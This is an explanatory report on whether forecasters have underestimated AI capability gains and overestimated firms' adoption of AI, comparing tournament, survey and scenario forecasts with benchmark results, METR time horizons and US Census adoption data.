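# Do forecasts underestimate capability gains and overestimate organizational adoption?

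## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover both capability and organizational adoption. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Organizational adoption is the use of a technology in an organization's regular work. The asymmetry is the common view that forecasts underestimate capability gains and overestimate adoption.

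Forecasters have underestimated AI's gains in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments). One question was about the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

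US firms provide an example of the second surprise. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Highfill and Samuels for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares those expectations with what firms reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. By late 2025, their expectations were about right. Unlike outside forecasters, these firms were predicting their own conduct, and a plan can slip because the budget went elsewhere, even if nobody misjudged the technology.

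### Where the claim comes from

The adoption half is much older than today's AI. People usually cite it as Amara's law, the idea that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was a systems engineer and for many years president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California. Other people named the law after him, which made him slightly uncomfortable. It is uncertain when he first stated it. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley asked the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo was sure that Amara had the idea before they met and guessed that it first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s.

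The name "Amara's law" was in use by June 2001, when Richard Dalton of the Institute wrote to a newsletter that had credited the saying to Saffo. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, passed on to a mailing list the correction and Dalton's remark that colleagues disagreed about the exact wording. Bill Gates had already included a version in the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, with two years for the overestimate and ten for the underestimate. The quotation site WIST (2023) traces similar phrases to the 1960s, and Saffo thought that vaguer ones went back to the early 1900s. Amara therefore phrased a common idea well, but did not base it on measurement.

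In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein tries to explain why the lore holds up. He argues that designers overlook ordinary obstacles inside organizations, such as procurement rules, compatibility checks, training and staff who like their routines. One of his examples is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists did not mind the help, but they chose the product for its coloured overlay, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. In the long run, he argues, firms get past such obstacles, and thousands of separate experiments together produce results that nobody planned.

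Amara's law and the asymmetry only partly overlap. Amara's law distinguishes short-term from long-term forecasts of a technology's effect, while the asymmetry distinguishes forecasts of capability from forecasts of adoption. Both imply that near-term forecasts of adoption run high. Amara's law also implies that forecasts twenty years out should run low, but the asymmetry, as people usually state it, doesn't include that reversal. Amara made no claim about test scores.

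In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Javier Prieto (2023) scored predictions about AI from the forecasting platform Metaculus. He found that they had underestimated progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers. His remaining questions covered economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, so none of his categories measured organizational adoption. He also doubted that all of the questions had much to do with AI. The list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, for instance, mostly covers machines that run numerical simulations. His result is therefore much weaker evidence about adoption by firms than about benchmarks.

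Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave the best-known recent version of the claim. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that models keep getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" but become useful at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect. A timeline is an estimate of how long it will take until AI can do nearly all the work that people do. In the same post, Patel dismisses the idea that slow adoption by companies explains the gap as "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most work requires.

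Patel argues that companies routinely take the risk of hiring strangers, and that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once. An AI that could learn on the job as they do would be easier to take on than a person, he says, because it could read a firm's files in minutes and the firm could copy a good one. Employers would then spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Since they don't, he concludes that the models still fall short, above all in learning from experience. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate what AI can do at work, and firms have good reason to adopt it slowly. Patel therefore describes the same pattern of errors as the asymmetry but rejects the usual explanation.

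Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, has since called this idea "the conventional wisdom" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the same post, she reported that her own predictions for 2025 had erred in the opposite direction.

### Five quantities that forecasts run together

Much of the disagreement about the asymmetry comes from treating capability, first use, depth of use, money spent and measured economic effect as the same thing. Capability is the easiest to score because a benchmark gives a number on a known date.

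First use, or the breadth of adoption, is the share of organizations that use a technology at all. Estimates of it can vary widely between surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) used Census Bureau data to find that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. A survey of senior executives in the same months put the US figure at 78%, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. A forecast of 40% would therefore have been far too high or far too low, depending on the survey.

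Survey estimates of AI adoption differ for several reasons. Large firms use AI more, so weighting the Census figure by employment raises it from 18% to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by researchers in the Federal Reserve System, attributes most of the variation between surveys to who is asked and whether the unit is a firm or a worker. Wording also matters. The Census Bureau asks one general question, while a European Union survey asks about eight specific technologies, a difference that the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* examines.

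The Census Bureau also changed its survey question in November 2025, from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, which implies a level just under 10%. It puts adoption at about 18% at the end of 2025. Some of that increase may be real, but a forecaster who had sensibly predicted 12% from the old series would seem to have greatly underestimated adoption.

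Depth of use is how much of an organization's work the technology touches, for example the share of work hours. Of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% used AI in three functions or fewer. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same in the figures for first use as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The two firms differ in absorption, which is the changes in processes, skills and structure through which an organization gets value from a technology it has adopted. Absorption can lag even where use is deep. If every employee has an AI assistant but each document still waits two weeks for approval, the firm has gained little.

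Customers' spending on AI can climb while first use by organisations barely rises, because a few customers may buy a great deal and households buy AI too. Spending also fits the asymmetry worst of the quantities considered. At the end of 2025, the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was nearly twice the median forecast in a survey analysed by the research group Epoch AI.

Measured economic effect means changes in output, productivity or employment that economists can trace to the technology. It can stay near zero long after adoption. The survey that found 78% of US firms using AI covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and over 90% of the firms reported no measurable change in headcount from AI over three years, according to AI News (2026). A forecaster who predicted large effects by now was wrong, but not necessarily about adoption. A critic would have to show separately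 that firms took up AI less than the forecaster assumed.

### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, and it usually follows an S-shaped curve. The share of users grows slowly at first because so few people use the technology that others rarely see it at work. It then climbs steeply as each new user makes others more likely to adopt the technology and suppliers fix early faults. Growth levels off when the only people left are reluctant or unsuited to the technology. Researchers often fit such curves with a formula called the Bass model.

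The S shape alone can produce both of Amara's errors. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that nearly every firm will use some technology in twenty years, but assumes that adoption will rise in a straight line from zero today. The line runs above the S for the first ten years, so the forecast is too high, and below it for the next ten, so the forecast is too low.

Even when a technology can do a job, adoption starts slowly. The adoption lag is the time between a technology being able to do a job and being widely used for it. The claim that forecasts overestimate organizational adoption means that forecasters underestimate this lag.

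### Scoring the direction of an error

A forecast of 60% followed by a result of 80% is an underestimate, and no statistics are necessary to see it. To learn how surprised the forecaster should be, one needs the whole forecast distribution, that is, the probability that the forecaster put on each possible result. Let F(x) be the probability of a result at or below x. Once the true result is known, the scorer reads off

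u = F(true result).

If u is 0.5, the result equaled the forecaster's median. If u is 0.95, the forecaster gave a 95% chance that the result would be lower, so the forecast was much too low.

A single value of u proves little, since even a perfect forecaster will see u above 0.95 one time in twenty. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold was a bad miss, but it is only one event. Over many questions, a sound forecaster's values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the forecasts are too low, and if they cluster near 0, the forecasts are too high. Either pattern shows forecast bias, an error that tends to go in the same direction across many forecasts. If the values cluster at both ends, the forecaster was overconfident but not biased in either direction.

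Prieto used this test, after flipping the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. He found no evidence of bias when he pooled all the questions. The bias appeared only when he sorted them by category, because forecasts that were too low on benchmarks and too high elsewhere had cancelled each other out. Any test of the asymmetry must therefore score each quantity separately. The number of questions can also overstate the amount of evidence. If one company releases one strong model and ten benchmark records fall in a week, that is much closer to one surprise than to ten.

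Comparing the two halves of the claim requires a common unit, since a miss of 20 points on a benchmark and a miss of 3 points on a business survey are not comparable as they stand. Time will serve. Take an invented benchmark on which the best score rises 20 points a year. A forecaster predicts 60% for the end of next year, and the result is 80%. The error in level is 20 points. Dividing it by the yearly rise gives an error in time:

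20 points ÷ 20 points a year = 1 year.

Benchmark scores passed 60% a year before the forecaster predicted, so the forecast was a year too late. Now suppose that the share of firms using AI rises 4 points a year, and that it is 9% when the forecast was 12%. At that rate, it would take another nine months to reach 12%, so the forecast was nine months too early. The adoption miss is smaller than the benchmark miss in percentage points, but the two are similar when measured in time.

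The conversion works when progress is steady, but progress is often uneven. In 2021, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, for each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% in June 2022. The actual best score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025, according to Jacob Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in*. By that measure, their predicted date was about three years too late. But the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so the same forecast would have looked far better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

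Deadlines still matter, because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own past predictions and finds that most of its misses were about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The report accepts the miss on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Amara's law fails that standard because it has no dates. Ridley suggests that expectations are about right some 15 years ahead, which can at least be checked.

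### What would count against the claim

The first half of the claim, that forecasts underestimate capability gains, would be wrong if benchmark results fell evenly across the forecast distributions, or if forecasts were too high as often as too low. There is some evidence for this. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts for 2025 were close to the outcome on most of the five benchmarks. Earlier forecasters overestimated progress. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected predictions from the early years of AI, including the mathematician I. J. Good's, from 1959, that a really useful artificial brain was about 20 years off. It also included Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within 10 years, which was about three decades too early. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated capability mainly in the past several years, rather than consistently.

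The claim that forecasts overestimate organizational adoption would be wrong if adoption matched or beat the forecasts. The Census Bureau's survey can test this repeatedly, because the share of firms that expect to be using AI within six months can be compared with the share that report using it six months later. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US firms reported using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

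A third possible result is that forecasts are too low on both capability and adoption, in which case forecasters are cautious about AI in general and there is no asymmetry. The cleanest test is to have the same people forecast both quantities for the same date, because a gap between two separate groups could come from who joined each group. Cotra did this on a small scale for 2025, using revenue as a proxy for use. Her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

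## Have forecasters underestimated AI capability gains?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI capability gains since about 2021. People who followed the field closely were nearly right about 2025, and a few expected too much. The evidence comes from comparing results with the dated, numerical predictions people made in tournaments, surveys and one detailed scenario.

### Three tournaments, 2019 to 2022

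In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters, who had to predict outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had a clear answer. On those, Prieto found that forecasts were too low for benchmarks, too high for computing power and research papers, and unbiased overall. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but chance could explain that.

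The forecasts were also not very good overall. Prieto used a log score, which rewards putting a lot of probability near the true result and gives zero for spreading it evenly over the whole range. The Metaculus forecasts averaged 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's resolved numerical questions. Forecasts that were too high were usually far too high, with the result falling in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution more often than in the next four tenths combined.

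Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which gave weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. Most of his own 69 questions came due before or very soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the tournament mainly shows how people forecast AI before the general public had used AI tools.

Forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's Hypermind contest were far off on MATH but did better on the three other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, college and professional subjects, they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best system scored 67.5%. On a video recognition benchmark they expected 73.0%, and the result was 75.3%. Their only overestimate was on a robustness benchmark, which measures how well an image classifier handles pictures altered to fool it. They expected 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%. Only the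 MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

Low effort may explain part of the Hypermind forecasters' underestimate, but probably not all of it. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, shared among 60 to 70 people over four yearly questions, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which faced no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for the best MATH score in 2026.

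The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The table gives the Institute's figures for the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
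| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on every row, and the superforecasters' were much lower. The four misses are related, though, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them and two are about mathematics.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The amount captured depends on companies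 building and running plants, so that question is closer to a forecast of adoption than of a test score. The result fits the pattern of underestimating capability and overestimating adoption, although the comparison is between AI and climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains this partly by the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

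### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers by the year in which the median expert expected the chance of success to reach 50%. He counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% ranges. They had been confident that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. Their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right.

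Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time AI reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median expert had predicted and eight of them outside the 90% ranges. Some had already happened when the experts answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the experts put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the experts had placed four to ten years away. The order in which the experts expected the milestones was also almost unrelated to the order in which AI reached them.

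The experts surveyed in 2022 had much more evidence than those surveyed in 2016 but made worse forecasts, partly because many of the predicted dates had moved later as time passed. For the median milestone, the expected year was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey.

Alexander's favorable verdict on the 2016 survey also depends on when he gave it. In 2023 a forecast with a distant date could be shown wrong only if AI had already reached the milestone. The experts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs or counterexamples confirmed by formal proof checkers. The 2016 date for that milestone was therefore about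 40 years too late. For physical tasks, the 2016 experts were too optimistic. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but none could when Alexander wrote.

AI researchers also seem to have underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, says he also underestimated AI's progress, having given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

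### People who follow AI closely, and their forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Most of the 421 respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

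| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
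| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The misses look different when measured in months of progress. The best Cybench score rose 47 points in the year, so the 20-point underestimate equals about five months. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose about 26 points, so the 7-point overestimate equals about three months. But OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% while the survey was still open. Measured from that score, progress was slower and the overestimate equals about nine months, which makes the respondents' worst overestimate larger than their worst underestimate.

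The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath is partly luck. During the survey, o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before then and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Still, respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. When they gave an 80% range, it contained the true value 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench.

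The survey also included questions about risk and public opinion. OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of risk, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise in 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Respondents with long timelines scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those with short timelines, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

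*AI 2027*, a scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most prominent forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI companies automating their own programming and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace for each 2025 prediction. Combining these scores, it found that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

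The overall pace depends on how one combines the predictions. The 15 predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. The scenario was furthest ahead of reality on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. For the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, the pace was either 1.04 or 0.66. The lower figure compares actual progress with a curve that contained an error when the group published it.

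By August 2026 the gap had narrowed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the narrowing may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, along with the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. They also judged that a mid-2026 section, in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together, had not come true.

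Todd describes *AI 2027* as a modal forecast rather than a median one, meaning that it follows the single course of events its writers thought most likely. Such a course can come well before the median when the possible delays are long. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, had a median of 2030 for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, which the scenario places in 2027. The scenario moved faster than actual events in 2025, but not all of its writers had expected that pace.

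Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had also thought it plausible that by the summer of 2025 AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that it did not. Progress was faster than its historical rate, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. Within months he was underestimating progress instead. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 had significantly exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 did so again after he had adjusted them.

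### The forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. AI progress overtook two of the panel's capability forecasts almost immediately.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a benchmark built from programming contests, on which the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast the best score on those hard problems. The median expert expected 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

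That miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the test set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each additional solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. Todd, who sat on the panel and had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. That would be eight of the 15 problems, so the experts' 14% was far too low, even allowing for the small test set.

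The other forecast was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success. In simplified form, the chance that it completes a task of length t is

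p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which p equals 0.8, and it is always shorter than h. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, nor that it can do any two-hour job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who already knows the project would.

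The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The best 80% horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Nearly all of the rise the panel expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks of the survey's opening. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

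METR has since had to extend its tasks. METR (2026) wrote in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and from May it marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

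If the working-week figure refers to a 50% success rate, as METR's headline figures usually do, it isn't directly comparable with the panel's 3.5 hours, which refers to an 80% success rate. In the spring of 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the same eight-to-one ratio held for GPT-6 Astra, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about five hours at 80%. This conversion is rough, and the tasks have changed, but five hours is above the median of all three groups with a month of the year left. Todd had forecast six hours.

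Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for 2026 was also too low, and her correction seems to have gone too far. In January she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, within a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. The models METR had measured by November reached about a working week, which is close to the 80th percentile of her original forecast and well short of the revised one.

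She had also estimated AI's chances of managing ten specific tasks during 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about five of the ten by the end of the year. By mid-August it had clearly managed two. Models had finished two Pokémon games, and several systems had earned a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. Whether AI had managed two others, a simple story game and a mathematics paper worthy of a top journal, was debatable. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video about on track. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

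One of her 2026 forecasts has held up well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, and in January she predicted that its highest value would be 169 by the end of the year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra raised it to 166. The index has lately risen by about 15 points a year, so the remaining gap equals two or three months of growth. This broad average has therefore risen roughly as she expected, while particular abilities, especially mathematics, have improved faster.

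FrontierMath is the clearest case of underestimation, although AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about it for 2025. In August 2025 Todd joined the expert panel and forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, higher than most of the panel. By September 2026 the best score was already 94%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Todd attributes his error partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the recent, faster trend would last. He had placed his forecasts halfway between that trend and the older one.

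Even the AI 2027 forecasters now think they underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the forecasters' most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance.

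This evidence is weaker than a benchmark score because it rests on expert judgment about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways. But the evidence continues a change that began earlier in the year, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

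Nearly all these forecasts concern tasks that a computer can check. METR's November update also covered work that depends on judgment, and models did much worse on it. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few people have published dated forecasts about such work, so it is unknown whether forecasters would have underestimated progress there too.

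### Which forecasters were too low, about right or too high

In Todd's comparison of forecasts from the past 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the results the most. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave the observed AI results less than half the probability that experts did. But in the spring of 2026, their median forecast for the year-end time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and they expected the eight-hour mark two years sooner. Superforecasters no longer seem especially cautious about AI.

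AI researchers and other subject experts also underestimated capability gains, but by less. They did well only in the 2016 survey, and only on milestones due by about 2023. In the 2022 and 2024 surveys, they expected much slower progress than occurred, as did the expert panel that forecast LiveCodeBench Pro results.

People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress have made the most accurate forecasts. AI Digest's respondents were about right for 2025, with errors in both directions. Cotra's forecasts were a little too high for 2025 and have mostly been too low for 2026, and Greenblatt's errors were similar. *AI 2027* was too high for 2025 and still somewhat too high in August 2026. METR's assessment then persuaded its writers that AI research was speeding up sooner than the scenario had predicted.

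Todd finds that leaders of AI companies are the main group that has been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. He bases this on his own reading of many loosely worded statements, without formally scoring them, from a period of unusually fast progress. Their predictions might look worse when progress is slower.

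## Have firms taken up AI more slowly than forecast?

US firms took up AI slightly more slowly than they expected in late 2023. Since then they have roughly matched their expectations, and by the autumn of 2026 they had exceeded them. Forecasts of how much work AI would touch are harder to score because the forecasters started from a figure about half as large as the later estimate. The prediction that AI agents would change companies' output in 2025 was too early for most firms.

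### What firms expected of themselves

Highfill and Samuels provide the most direct test. They find that adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and has lately been close to expectations. Their data come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of 1.2 million businesses. The Bureau surveys 200,000 of them every two weeks, so it contacts each firm every twelve weeks. It has asked about AI since September 2023, and its question about current use covers the past two weeks. About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

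Because Highfill and Samuels compare totals, opposite errors cancel. If one firm drops its plan to use AI and another starts using it without having planned to, the total still matches the forecast. Firms that already use AI presumably expect to continue, so the expected share will rarely be below the current one. The forecast should therefore be scored on the increase that firms expected over the current share.

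In the third quarter of 2023, firms forecast that their use of AI would grow by more than 25%. It grew by 14%, so the forecast was too high by about four fifths. The miss was small in percentage points because only 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Growth of 25% would have raised that share to about 4.6%, and growth of 14% to about 4.2%. At the pace of those months, firms would have reached 4.6% about five months late.

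A gap of 0.4 points can depend on which survey rounds go into the average. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, made much the same comparison with data up to September 2025. He puts the share of firms using AI at 4.6% at the beginning of 2024, about what firms had expected. He also found that more firms expected to use AI from August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025. It then began to rise faster, roughly when firms had expected.

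The table extends the comparison to autumn 2026. The later outcomes come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists the Census Bureau's national figure for every round since November 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the expectations for spring 2026.

| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI within six months | Share using it later | Error in the forecast |
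|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 4.6% | about 4.2% | 0.4 points too high |
| Early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% | close to none |
| November 2025 | about 21% | 20.6% | under 1 point too high |
| Early May 2026 | 23% at most | 24.6% after five months | at least 1 point too low |

In November 2025, firms forecast a level of AI adoption that they passed at the end of June, about six weeks late. Firms that answered in the spring of 2026 underestimated adoption, and by the start of November 25% were using AI. These overestimates and underestimates each amount to at most a few months of growth.

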